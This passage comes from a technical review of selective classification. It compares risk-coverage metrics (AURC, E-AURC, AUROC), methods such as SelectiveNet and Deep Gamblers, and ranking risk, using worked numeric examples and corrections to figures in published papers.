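The gains extended to probability estimates. Geifman and colleagues turned the scores into probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. The Brier score improved in all 14 cases, for example from 0.178 to 0.137 for softmax response on CIFAR-100.

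### Equally useless scores, unequal results

Subtracting AURC* was meant to allow comparisons between problems of different difficulty. Cattelan and Silva (2023) explain in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* why AURC alone doesn't allow them. A model with a 5% error rate and random confidence has an AURC of 0.05. By the formula above, a model with an error rate of about 30% has the same AURC if its confidence ranks its errors perfectly.

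E-AURC only partly solves the problem, as Galil and colleagues showed with two models that give every prediction the same confidence. One is right 20% of the time and the other 80%. Neither can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so a measure of ranking should treat them equally. Their AURCs equal their error rates, 0.8 and 0.2, and the lowest possible values are 0.482 and 0.022. The E-AURCs are therefore 0.318 and 0.178, so the more accurate model appears to rank better. (These figures match a sum over 100 examples. The integral gives 0.322 and 0.179.)

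In general, a constant or random score has an E-AURC of

r − AURC* = −(1 − r) ln(1 − r)

This is highest, at 0.37, when the model is right 37% of the time, and falls to 0.049 at 95% accuracy. That is slightly lower than the 0.051 for softmax response on CIFAR-100, even though softmax response is clearly useful there. In the paper's example curve for that dataset, abstaining on the less confident half of the images reduces the error rate from 29% to about 6%.

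Geifman and colleagues took it as a point in favour of E-AURC that its values were low on the easy datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and high on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Much of that pattern could come from accuracy. Their networks had error rates of 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and 3.5% on SVHN, for which a useless score would have E-AURCs of 0.062 and 0.035. Softmax response has 8% of the useless value on CIFAR-10 and 12% on SVHN, so relative to that baseline it ranks worse on SVHN, although its E-AURC there is lower. (Cattelan and Silva's normalised AURC is this ratio.)

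The objection doesn't affect the snapshot results, because each comparison is between two scores for the same predictions. Both scores have the same AURC*, so AURC and E-AURC rank them in the same order.

### When accuracy matters too

AURC is sensitive to accuracy, which makes it a poor measure of ranking but can make it useful for choosing a whole system. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue for AURC on these grounds in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Some confidence-scoring methods change how the classifier is trained and therefore which errors it makes. Such a method can improve its ranking score by causing additional errors that are easy to detect.

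The ten predictions can illustrate this. Suppose a new training method turns the right prediction at rank 9 into a wrong one and changes nothing else:

| | Three errors | Four errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.174 |

The new model is no better at any coverage and is worse at the two highest, so its AURC is worse. Its AUROC and E-AURC both improve, however, because the extra error is near the bottom of the ranking, where errors should be.

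AURC and E-AURC together can also show whether a difference between models comes from accuracy or from ranking. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports both for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, trained with and without mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. AURC was almost the same, 0.094 without mixup and 0.095 with it. E-AURC rose from 0.051 to 0.058, so AURC* must have fallen from 0.043 to 0.037, which corresponds to a drop in the error rate from about 28% to 26%. Mixup made the network more accurate but worse at ranking its errors, and the two effects roughly cancelled out when averaged over all coverages. Mixup is therefore the better choice for a user who needs an answer for every image, but a user who can decline many of them may do better without it.

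AURC was not yet widely used for evaluation when Jaeger and colleagues recommended it. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub, Bungert and colleagues call it the most common measure that covers all thresholds. They propose replacing it, however, because a few very confident errors can dominate the average.

The average also includes coverages that a given user would never choose. If the useful range is known, Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the selective risk over that range only. Anyone who does this has to report the range, because it can change the result. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a claim about one signal of a language model's reliability, whether its uncertainty falls steadily as it reasons. The claim was that this signal has a lower AURC than all the alternatives that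 take little compute. The original study did not document how it calculated the area. Its AURC for a perfect ranking of 300 problems at 63.0% accuracy was 0.068, which matches neither the full curve (0.079) nor the curve up to 73.7% coverage, the share of problems where uncertainty fell steadily (about 0.01). The reproduction therefore calculated the area over both ranges. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the claim held over both ranges for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only over the shorter range for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Across all the models and datasets tested, the claim did not hold over either range.

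## 2016 to 2023: Training the rejection rule with the classifier

Most of the methods so far put a threshold on the classifier's own confidence. A designer could instead train a separate rejection rule alongside the classifier. In 2008, Bartlett and Wegkamp included a penalty for rejecting in the training loss, but their classifier still abstained wherever its own output was close to zero. In 2016, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in *Learning with Rejection* that this can be too restrictive.

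### When distance from the boundary is the wrong score

Their model has two functions, a classifier h and a rejection function r. For classes −1 and +1, the model rejects x when r(x) ≤ 0 and otherwise predicts the sign of h(x). The loss is 1 for an error and c for a rejection. A threshold γ on confidence is the special case r(x) = |h(x)| − γ. If h can be any function, this special case can achieve the lowest expected loss, because setting h(x) = P(+1 | x) − 1/2 and γ = 1/2 − c gives Chow's rule. If h must come from a limited class, such as linear functions, the special case can have a higher expected loss than another choice of r.

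In their example, the inputs lie on a line. All labels to the right of a cut point θ are +1. Labels just to the left are all −1, but those further left are mixed. The best linear classifier cuts at θ, and the inputs to reject are those at the far left. These are far from θ, so |h(x)| gives them high confidence.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Below 0.3 the label is −1 or +1 with equal probability, from 0.3 to 0.6 it is −1, and above 0.6 it is +1. A classifier that cuts at 0.6 gets 15% of inputs wrong. With a rejection cost of 0.3, rejecting everything below 0.3 removes all the errors and gives an average loss of 0.09. A threshold on distance from the cut first rejects inputs near 0.6, where the classifier is always right. Rejecting 30% of inputs this way raises selective risk from 15% to 21%. Even if the cut can move, the best rule of this kind rejects nothing and has an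 average loss of 0.15.

A model that estimated P(+1 | x) correctly would give 0.5 to every input below 0.3, and a threshold on that probability would reject exactly those inputs. The example therefore applies to classifiers too simple to represent these probabilities.

To train both functions, Cortes and colleagues minimise a convex loss:

max( 1 + (r(x) − y·h(x))/2, c·(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 )

The first term penalises accepting an input with the wrong label, and the second penalises rejecting. With c = 0.25, the ideal values are h = ±2.5 and r = 0.5 for an input the model should answer, and h = 0 and r = −0.75 for one it should reject. The loss is then 0 for a right answer, 2.5 for a wrong one and 0.625 for a rejection, which is 2.5 times the true loss in each case. Minimising it over all functions leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule. A separate r adds to what must be learned, so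 the paper's bound on the true loss has a complexity term for each of the two families of functions.

They compared this method with Bartlett and Wegkamp's on seven small public datasets. The table shows the results for c = 0.25.

| Dataset | Cost, threshold on h | Cost, learned r | Rejected, threshold on h | Rejected, learned r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 19% | 2% |
| skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9% | 5% |
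| banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 7% | 4% |
| haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 88% | 44% |
| pima | 0.241 | 0.171 | 6% | 70% |
| australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 14% | 17% |
| liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 40% | 98% |

The learned rule had lower loss on six datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On liver, it rejected nearly every input, which gives a loss of 0.25 and requires no learning. The pima result contains a mistake, because rejecting 70% of inputs at 0.25 each gives a loss of 0.175 before any errors are counted. Adding the printed errors brings it to 0.218, still below 0.241.

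Cortes and colleagues also adjusted the older method's threshold until both methods rejected the same number of inputs, and report that the older method made more errors on every dataset. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because on the australian dataset, raising the rejection rate from 14% to 17% supposedly increases the error rate from about 8% to 35%. The experiments also omit the most obvious alternative, a threshold on estimated probabilities. A companion paper, *Boosting with Abstention* (2016), reports improvements over two confidence-based algorithms.

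### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) brought joint training to deep networks in *SelectiveNet*. They motivate it with an exam on ten topics in which each student answers five questions of their choice. Alice studies only the five easiest topics while Bob studies all ten, and the example implies that Alice should do better. Similarly, a network that will classify only 70% of images might do better if its training focuses on those images.

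SelectiveNet has a shared body, in their image experiments a VGG-16, and three output heads:

- The prediction head f gives the class probabilities.
- The selection head g gives one number between 0 and 1, and the network answers when it is above a threshold, initially 0.5.
- The auxiliary head h predicts the classes too, but only during training.

For a target coverage c, the loss for the first two heads is

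L(f, g) = Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) g(xᵢ) / Σᵢ g(xᵢ) + λ · max(0, c − φ̂(g))²

The first part is the selective risk, with each loss weighted by g, and φ̂(g) is the average of g. The second part penalises coverage below the target c, with λ set to 32. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3.0, and c is 0.8. Accepting all four gives a loss of 0.9. Rejecting the worst reduces coverage to 0.75 and gives an average of 0.2 plus a penalty of 0.08, or 0.28 in total. Rejecting the two worst reduces coverage to 0.5 and gives 0.15 plus a penalty of 2.88, or 3.03 in total.

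With this loss alone, the network could learn to fit only a convenient subset of images before it had learned useful features. The auxiliary head prevents this because its ordinary loss includes every image. Training minimises the average of the two losses.

The penalty doesn't guarantee the target coverage on new data. A network trained for 70% coverage answered on 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore reset the threshold on g using held-out images, which need no labels because coverage doesn't depend on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, 5,000 such images are enough to bring the true coverage within two percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

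On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had a selective risk of 2.43% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for the softmax response of a standard VGG-16. At 70% coverage, it lowered the risk from 0.42% to 0.32%. On pictures of cats and dogs, it lowered the risk at 80% coverage from 0.68% to 0.35%. On SVHN the gain was smaller, from 0.61% to 0.53% at 80% coverage, and there was none at 95%. Some of these differences amount to very few images, such as about 22 errors instead of 29 at 70% coverage on CIFAR-10.

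Each target coverage needed its own training run, but another of their experiments suggests that matching the training target to the coverage used in testing matters little. They tested each network at every coverage by resetting its threshold. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for the network trained for 80%. It did worse only far from its target, with a risk of 0.51% at 70% coverage, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%. If the main benefit came from learning to ignore the hardest images, as in the exam story, the specialised networks should have had a clearer advantage.

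### An extra class for abstaining

*Deep Gamblers* avoids the repeated training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) add one output to an ordinary classifier with m classes and treat prediction as a bet. The gambler divides a stake of 1 among the classes and may keep part of it. A bet on the right class pays o times the amount, other bets are lost, and the reserve keeps its value. If p_y is the share on the true class and p₀ is the reserve, training maximises the average of

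log(o · p_y + p₀)

The payoff o has to be between 1 and m, the number of classes. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should keep everything. Above m, spreading the stake evenly over all classes guarantees a profit, so the gambler has no reason to keep anything.

Suppose the payoff is 2 and the most probable class has probability p. If p is above 0.5, the gambler does best to keep 2(1 − p) in reserve and bet the rest on that class. The reserve is 0.2 at p = 0.9 and 0.8 at p = 0.6. Below 0.5, the gambler keeps everything. The ideal reserve therefore ranks inputs the same way as the largest class probability, except that it ties all inputs for which that probability is below 0.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the best rejection score follows from the class probabilities without any training. They argue that the real benefit of their loss is a better internal representation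 of the images.

At test time, the user can get any coverage by moving a threshold on the reserve. During training on CIFAR-10 with payoffs below 6.3, however, the network learned to abstain on everything unless it first trained for 100 epochs with the ordinary loss.

The table shows the percentage of errors among accepted CIFAR-10 images. Liu and colleagues copied the figures for the other two methods from the SelectiveNet paper.

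| Coverage | Standard network, softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers, o = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The Deep Gamblers network already makes fewer errors at full coverage, so part of its advantage does not come from abstaining. But on SVHN, where its accuracy was about the same as the standard network's, its selective risk at 90% coverage was still lower (0.76% against 0.89%). Liu and colleagues estimated the margins of error in an unusual way, using networks with neighbouring payoffs instead of repeating the training with the same payoff.

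### Keeping the network and discarding its selection head

Both 2019 papers compared a standard network and its softmax response with a new network and its learned confidence score, so either the network or the score could explain the gain. In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Leo Feng and colleagues tested the new networks with the old score. They trained the networks with the new losses, then ignored the selection head or the extra class and put the threshold on the largest class probability.

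This worked better than the learned scores by a significant margin, at every coverage and on every dataset they used, and it took no extra computation. The two scores rank the same predictions, so the learned score must have been worse at ranking the network's errors. The advantage over standard training therefore came from the classifier, including its softmax response, rather than from the separate rejection rule. Feng and colleagues improved the results further by adding a penalty on the entropy of the class probabilities, which encourages the network to concentrate its probability on few classes. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) includes, as a separate method, the combination of SelectiveNet's loss, this penalty and a threshold on softmax response.

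The selection head may be weak because it learns from training images, on which a large network makes few errors. Even in a standard network, confidence on training images is a poor guide to confidence on new ones. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set a softmax threshold that accepted 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it accepted only 60% of the test images.

*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) repeats the finding that SelectiveNet does better with softmax response, which the classifier already provides, than with its own selection score. It then uses softmax response to guide the selection head during training. On four image datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the guided head did better than the original, especially at low coverage. Researchers still train abstain classes, and Rabanser and Papernot included one in their 2025 experiments. Like Liu and colleagues, they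 began with ordinary training, in their case for half of the epochs. The question whether a trained rejection rule beats the model's own confidence also arises for language models trained to abstain.

Averaging several classifiers in an ensemble can also give a better classifier. Ding, Cao and Luo found in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* (2023) that an ensemble with a threshold on its largest average probability was still among the best methods for selective classification. They split the test inputs of three image and three text datasets by how much the ensemble's members disagreed. Averaging only on the half with the most disagreement gave almost the same risk-coverage curve as averaging on all inputs. If two networks each give 0.99 to a different class, the input would be accepted with high confidence using either network alone, but their average gives neither class much more than 0.5,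 so the input ranks lower.

### What remains of the 2016 argument

Feng and colleagues' result is consistent with Cortes and colleagues' example. The classifier in that example is a single cut point and its score is the distance from that point, whereas a deep network can give a probability near 0.5 to inputs far from any boundary. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) states that softmax response gives the best possible ranking if, for every input, the largest probability equals the chance that the prediction is right. Real networks don't meet this condition exactly, so a separate rejection rule could in principle do better. For example, it could correct probabilities that are too high for one class and too low for another, as Fumera and colleagues did with a separate threshold for each class.

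SelectiveNet is also a limited test of the 2016 proposal, because its selection head works from the same internal representation as its prediction head, whereas Cortes and colleagues let the rejection function use different features from the classifier. The 2023 result does refute the inference that SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers had lower error rates because their rejection scores were better.

The comparison also covers only classification. A network that predicts a quantity has no softmax response to use as a confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a version of SelectiveNet to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, and compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, which needed 200 runs of the network per prediction. At full coverage, the mean squared errors were about equal, at 38.5 and 39.0. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet's error fell to 27.9 and dropout's to 33.7.

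## 2023: Confidence judged by how it ranks errors

Feng and colleagues tried both confidence scores on the same network, so they could tell a better score from a better classifier. Comparing scores across networks is harder because AURC and E-AURC both depend on accuracy. Galil and colleagues needed a measure without this dependence to study 523 image classifiers, so they used the probability that κ ranks a correct prediction above an incorrect one.

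### From an ideal order to a probability

The ideal confidence function that Geifman and El-Yaniv described in 2017 satisfies, for any two labelled inputs,

κ(x₁) ≤ κ(x₂) if and only if ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) ≥ ℓ(f(x₂), y₂)

This condition uses the actual loss of each prediction. With the 0/1 loss, κ must give one score to every right prediction and a single lower score to every wrong one. Where labels are noisy, no function of the input can do this. Two patients with identical test results may have different illnesses. The same diagnosis is then right for one and wrong for the other, but κ gives both the same score.

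A year later, Geifman and colleagues replaced the loss with the probability of an error:

κ(x₁) ≤ κ(x₂) if and only if Pr[f(x₁) ≠ y₁] ≥ Pr[f(x₂) ≠ y₂]

Each probability is for a given input, so it is Chow's conditional error q(x) for the classifier f. The function 1 − q(x) satisfies the condition, although in practice nobody knows q exactly. The condition doesn't measure how far a κ falls short, so a score that misorders one pair fails just as a random score does. The 2018 paper used E-AURC to grade imperfect scores.

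Galil and colleagues turned the ordering itself into a measure. Draw two labelled inputs at random, keep the pair only if their losses differ, and call the input with the larger loss x₁. The ranking performance of κ is

Pr[κ(x₁) < κ(x₂) | ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) > ℓ(f(x₂), y₂)]

The definition again uses actual losses, which any labelled test set provides, but it measures only how often confidence ranks them correctly. It first appeared in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2022), an earlier version of the study with 484 classifiers.

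### Counting pairs

The ten predictions in the first section, seven right and three wrong, form 21 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. The wrong prediction at rank 4 has three right ones above it, the one at rank 8 has six, and the one at rank 10 has all seven. So the right prediction ranks higher in 16 of the 21 pairs, and the ranking performance is 16/21 = 0.762. The other 24 of the 45 pairs don't count because their predictions are both right or both wrong.

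With the 0/1 loss and no tied scores, this probability equals AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the threshold falls, the curve plots the share of right predictions accepted against the share of wrong predictions accepted. When the model accepts its first, second and third errors, it has already accepted 3/7, 6/7 and 7/7 of the right predictions. The area is the average of these heights, again 16/21.

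A program can count the pairs in order without comparing every pair. It ranks the predictions from 1 for the lowest score to 10 for the highest, then adds the ranks of the seven right predictions, which gives 44. Subtracting 28, the smallest possible sum of seven ranks, leaves 16 pairs in order. This count is the statistic used in the Mann–Whitney U test, which Galil and colleagues list as related to AUROC.

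Two older correlation measures use the same counts. Let c be the number of pairs in order and d the number out of order. Goodman and Kruskal's γ, from 1954, is

γ = (c − d) / (c + d) = 11/21 = 0.524

Without tied scores, this is 2 · AUROC − 1. Kendall's τ has the same numerator but divides it by the number of all pairs:

τ = (c − d) / (n(n − 1)/2) = 11/45 = 0.244

Galil and colleagues note that γ and τ are identical when there are no tied values. With the 0/1 loss, classification always produces ties when there are more than two predictions, because at least two of them must have equal losses. A perfect ranking of the ten predictions therefore has a τ of only 21/45 = 0.467, and this maximum depends on accuracy. AUROC and γ can reach 1 for any model that makes both right and wrong predictions.

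Psychologists have used γ for decades to study how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Human results on various tasks, converted to AUROC, tend to lie between 0.6 and 0.75. The ImageNet classifiers scored 0.77 to 0.88, though Galil and colleagues call such comparisons somewhat unfair because the task requires great sensitivity.

### Ranking risk

The complement of ranking performance is a form of ranking risk, a term that Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2018) use in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, a paper first published in 2008. They had in mind search engines that order documents by relevance and banks that order borrowers by reliability. A ranking rule r(x, x′) is 1 if it puts x above x′ and −1 if it does the opposite. If Y and Y′ are the true labels, with higher values for better items, the ranking risk is

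L(r) = Pr[(Y − Y′) · r(X, X′) < 0]

For a classifier's confidence, Y is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. L covers all pairs, including those with equal labels, which no rule can put in the wrong order. Two independent draws give one right and one wrong prediction with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the error rate. If no scores are tied, therefore,

L = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUROC)

For the ten predictions, L is 0.42 × 0.238 = 0.10. Counting pairs gives the same result. Two draws with replacement have 100 equally likely outcomes, and 10 of these are misordered because each of the five misordered pairs can be drawn in either order. To estimate L for new data, Clémençon and colleagues exclude outcomes where the same input is drawn twice, which leaves 5 misordered pairs out of 45, or 0.11.

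The factor 2p(1 − p) makes L a poor way to compare models with different error rates. A model with 95% accuracy and random confidence has an L of 0.0475, which is lower than 0.10 although its scores are useless. The conditional ranking risk, 1 − AUROC, is 0.5 for random confidence at any accuracy. (AUGRC, a summary measure from 2024, deliberately retains the dependence on accuracy.)

The unconditional definition is still in use. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (Davy, Clémençon and Laclau, 2026) lists it among several measures that average over pairs. A set of 10,000 inputs has about 50 million pairs. AUROC can be computed by sorting the inputs instead of comparing every pair, but other pairwise measures, such as distances between image representations, can require a separate calculation for each pair. The paper shows that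 a sample of pairs can be enough for learning. If the number of sampled pairs grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, the error bound still shrinks like 1/√n, as it does with all pairs.

### Tied scores

Galil and colleagues' definition has two strict inequalities, one for the losses and one for the scores. If the condition on the losses were ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ instead, pairs of two right predictions would also count, and giving them different scores would raise κ's result. A κ that ranks all seven right predictions above all three wrong ones would get 0.65 if it used ten different scores, but only 0.30 if it used one score for right predictions and another for wrong ones, even though both versions separate the errors perfectly.

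The condition on the scores determines how ties count. The table compares three conventions on the ten predictions, using the original scores, the two scores left by histogram binning, and a constant score. Binning leaves 8 of the 21 mixed pairs in order, 3 out of order and 10 tied.

| Scores | Ties count as wrong (κ₁ < κ₂) | Ties count as right (κ₁ ≤ κ₂) | Ties count one half (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
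| Ten different values | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| Two values | 0.381 | 0.857 | 0.619 |
| One value | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

If ties count as right, a constant score gets a perfect result even though it is useless. This is a good reason to avoid κ₁ ≤ κ₂, but Galil and colleagues give the wrong value for the constant score's result. They print Acc · (1 − Acc), where Acc is the accuracy. This product is at most 0.25 and is the probability of drawing a wrong prediction first and a right one second. The definition is conditional on having drawn such a pair, so the correct value is 1 at any accuracy, which makes their argument stronger. The 2022 version has the same mistake.

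The strict definition also has a problem, because it gives a constant score 0, which is worse than a coin toss, and adding random noise to the score would raise the result to 0.5. Counting ties as one half avoids both problems, because it gives the average result of breaking the ties at random. Galil and colleagues do this implicitly when they give a model with constant confidence an AUROC of 0.5. Their formula therefore equals AUROC only when no mixed pair has tied scores.

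Ties also affect the other identities. For the two binned scores, γ excludes the tied pairs and is (8 − 3)/11 = 0.455, while 2 · AUROC − 1 is 0.238. Clémençon and colleagues define the area under the curve with ≥, which gives a constant score an area of 1, but their conversion from L gives 0.5. Neural networks can produce ties among their most confident predictions because the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds every probability above about 0.99999997 to exactly 1.

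### The best possible order

With the 0/1 loss, ordering inputs by their conditional error q(x) gives the lowest ranking risk that any confidence function can achieve for the classifier. To see this, take two inputs with conditional errors q and q′ and independent labels. If κ puts the first input on top, the pair is out of order when the first prediction is wrong and the second is right, which has probability q(1 − q′). With the second input on top, the probability is q′(1 − q). The difference is

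q(1 − q′) − q′(1 − q) = q − q′

The input with the smaller conditional error should therefore rank higher. If q is 0.1 and q′ is 0.3, this order is wrong with probability 0.07 and the opposite order with probability 0.27. Ranking inputs from lowest to highest q(x) puts every pair in its better order, so it minimises L. It also maximises AUROC, because the error rate p in the conversion formula does not depend on κ. This is a special case of a proposition by Clémençon and colleagues, who also show that each misordered pair adds |q − q′| to the risk.

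The same order gives the lowest selective risk at every coverage, as Chow argued in 1957 for the best classifier. A short proof covers any other classifier too. The selective risk of a rule g with coverage c is E[q(x) g(x)] / c. Let g* accept all inputs with q(x) below a cut-off β, reject all those above it, and accept as many of those exactly at β as it needs to reach coverage c. For any other rule g with the same coverage,

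E[q(x)(g(x) − g*(x))] = E[(q(x) − β)(g(x) − g*(x))] ≥ 0

The two expectations are equal because g and g* have the same coverage, so the term with β averages to zero. The second expectation cannot be negative because its two factors never have opposite signs. Where q(x) is below β, g* is 1 and neither factor is positive. Where q(x) is above β, g* is 0 and neither factor is negative. So no rule with the same coverage can make fewer errors than g*.

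Even this order leaves some ranking risk. In Chow's example with two overlapping intervals, the 3/8 of inputs in the overlap have a conditional error of 1/3, and the rest have none. The overlap therefore contains all the errors and 2/7 of the correct predictions, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two. With ties counting one half, the highest possible AUROC is 5/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.857. An AUROC below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a better confidence function exists.

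For imperfect scores, a better AUROC doesn't guarantee a better risk-coverage curve. Suppose one score puts the three errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and another puts them at ranks 5, 6 and 7:

| | Errors at ranks 1, 9, 10 | Errors at ranks 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| Selective risk at coverage 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Selective risk at coverage 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.197 |

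The score with the better AUROC has the worse AURC, although the predictions are the same. AUROC gives equal weight to all pairs, wherever they are in the ranking. One confident error puts only 7 pairs out of order, but it raises the selective risk at every coverage.

Such disagreements can occur only when the risk-coverage curves cross. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove that for two equally accurate models, one is at least as good as the other everywhere on the risk-coverage curve exactly when it is at least as good everywhere on the ROC curve. But their conclusion that AURC and AUROC are consistent whenever the predictions are the same is too strong.

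### The same order for different users

As the first section described, Franc and colleagues showed that the best rule for abstaining puts a cut-off on the conditional expected loss r(x), whether the user sets a penalty for abstaining, a maximum selective risk or a minimum coverage. With the 0/1 loss, r(x) is q(x). The result holds for any given classifier, including one that makes more errors than necessary.

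Suppose a classifier's inputs fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of inputs | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% |
| Medium | 30% | 10% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% |

A user who counts an abstention as 0.2 of an error should accept the easy and medium groups, because both have a conditional error below 0.2. Coverage is then 80%, and selective risk is (0.01 + 0.03)/0.8 = 5%. A user who requires at least 80% coverage should accept the same two groups, as should one who caps selective risk at 5%.

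The ceiling applies to the average risk, not to individual inputs. The medium group's error rate of 10% is twice the ceiling, but the easy group lowers the average enough to meet it. If the user raises the ceiling to 8%, the rule can also accept each hard input with probability 0.375. Coverage rises to 87.5%, and the selective risk is (0.04 + 0.03)/0.875 = 8%.

None of these users needs to know r(x) if they have a score that puts the inputs in the same order. Franc and colleagues call this a proper uncertainty score. Unlike κ, it is higher for inputs that the model should reject first. The user still has to find a cut-off, for example with one of the methods from the 2017 section, but if the requirements change, only the cut-off has to change.

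Franc and colleagues propose two ways to learn such a score for an existing classifier. One trains a model to predict the classifier's loss from the input. The other minimises a new training loss, SELE, which closely approximates AURC and is easier to optimise. They prove that both methods lead to a proper score given unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of functions. In their experiments, scores learned with SELE consistently beat common baselines and did about as well as methods that work only for particular types of model.

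### Losses with more than two values

Galil and colleagues state their definition for any loss, though their experiments use only the 0/1 loss. With other losses, the two optimality results above can give different orderings. Ranking inputs from lowest to highest expected loss still minimizes selective risk, but ranking performance depends only on which of two losses is larger, not on the size of the difference.

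In some cases, no score puts every pair in its better order. Suppose each of three inputs has three equally likely losses:

- input A: 2, 4 or 9
- input B: 1, 6 or 8
- input C: 3, 5 or 7

A has a larger loss than B in five of the nine possible combinations, so B should rank above A. B has a larger loss than C in five of nine, so C should rank above B. But C also has a larger loss than A in five of nine, so A should rank above C. These requirements form a circle, so a score can satisfy at most two of them. The order C, B, A ranks a pair correctly with an average probability of 14/27 = 0.519, and the reverse order with 13/27 = 0.481. But all three inputs have an expected loss of 5, so the expected selective risk is also 5 whichever inputs the model accepts.

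A more serious conflict can arise with only two inputs. The safe input always has a loss of 1, while the risky input has a loss of 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The risky input has the smaller loss 90% of the time, so ranking performance is highest when κ ranks it first. A model that answers only the top-ranked input then has an expected loss of 10, compared with 1 if it answered only the safe input.

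Clémençon and colleagues define the best rule for ordering each pair and point out that a single score can reproduce it only for some distributions. Examples include labels with two values and numerical labels that equal a function of the input plus symmetric noise, with the same noise distribution for every input. For squared error, if the prediction errors are normally distributed around zero and differ only in their spread, the input with the larger spread has the larger expected loss and is also more likely to have the larger loss in a pair, so ranking by either gives the same order. Where losses are very uneven, as with rare but serious mistakes, selective risk is the safer measure.

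### Two models for the stock market

Galil and colleagues use the two imaginary stock-market models from the first section to show how much the choice of measure matters. Each model predicts whether a stock will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

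| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.23 | 0.93 | A |
| Brier score | 0.096 | 0.54 | A |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| E-AURC | 0.049 | 0 | B |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | B |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy | 0 | 0.40 | B |
| Coverage at 90% accuracy | 1 | 0.44 | A |

The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(probability of the true class). The example doesn't specify the probabilities of the two classes that the model doesn't predict, but splitting the remainder evenly between them reproduces the printed figures. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.95 when it is right and 0.025 when it is wrong, so its result is

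0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 3.689 = 0.23

With three classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all three. For Model B, this sum is 0.24 when the model is right and 0.74 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.54.

Model B's AURC of 0.23 comes from the formula in the 2018 section and replaces the printed 0.12, which also appears in the 2022 version. Even a rough estimate using a straight line from zero risk at 0.4 coverage to 60% risk at full coverage gives 0.18. With the correction, Model A still has the better AURC, but by a factor of almost five instead of a little over two.

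AUROC is 1 for Model B because all its right predictions have higher confidence than all its wrong ones. For Model A, every pair of one right and one wrong prediction is tied in confidence. B has better coverage at a required accuracy (SAC) only if the requirement is above 95%, because A can answer everything at 95% or below. At 90%, B can answer 44% of the time if it accepts a few of its low-confidence predictions at random. Galil and colleagues say that SAC reveals B's advantage perfectly, but this is true only for requirements above 95%.

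B's poor calibration is easy to fix. Replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0 reduces its ECE to zero without changing the ranking. No such replacement can improve A's ranking, because A has only one score. This is a good reason to measure ranking separately from calibration, but it doesn't make B the better model for every investor. Galil and colleagues give the counterexample of a weather forecaster who cannot abstain. For that forecaster, AUROC and selective risk are irrelevant, and ECE or the Brier score would be more useful.

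### Can more errors improve AUROC?

Ding and colleagues had already objected to AUROC in 2019. They trained a DenseNet, an image network with 100 layers, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 images. They then counted the m correct predictions with the lowest confidence as wrong, without changing any confidence scores. The altered network is no better than the original at any threshold, but its AUROC is higher. The last column of the table shows the AURC minus the lowest possible AURC at that accuracy.

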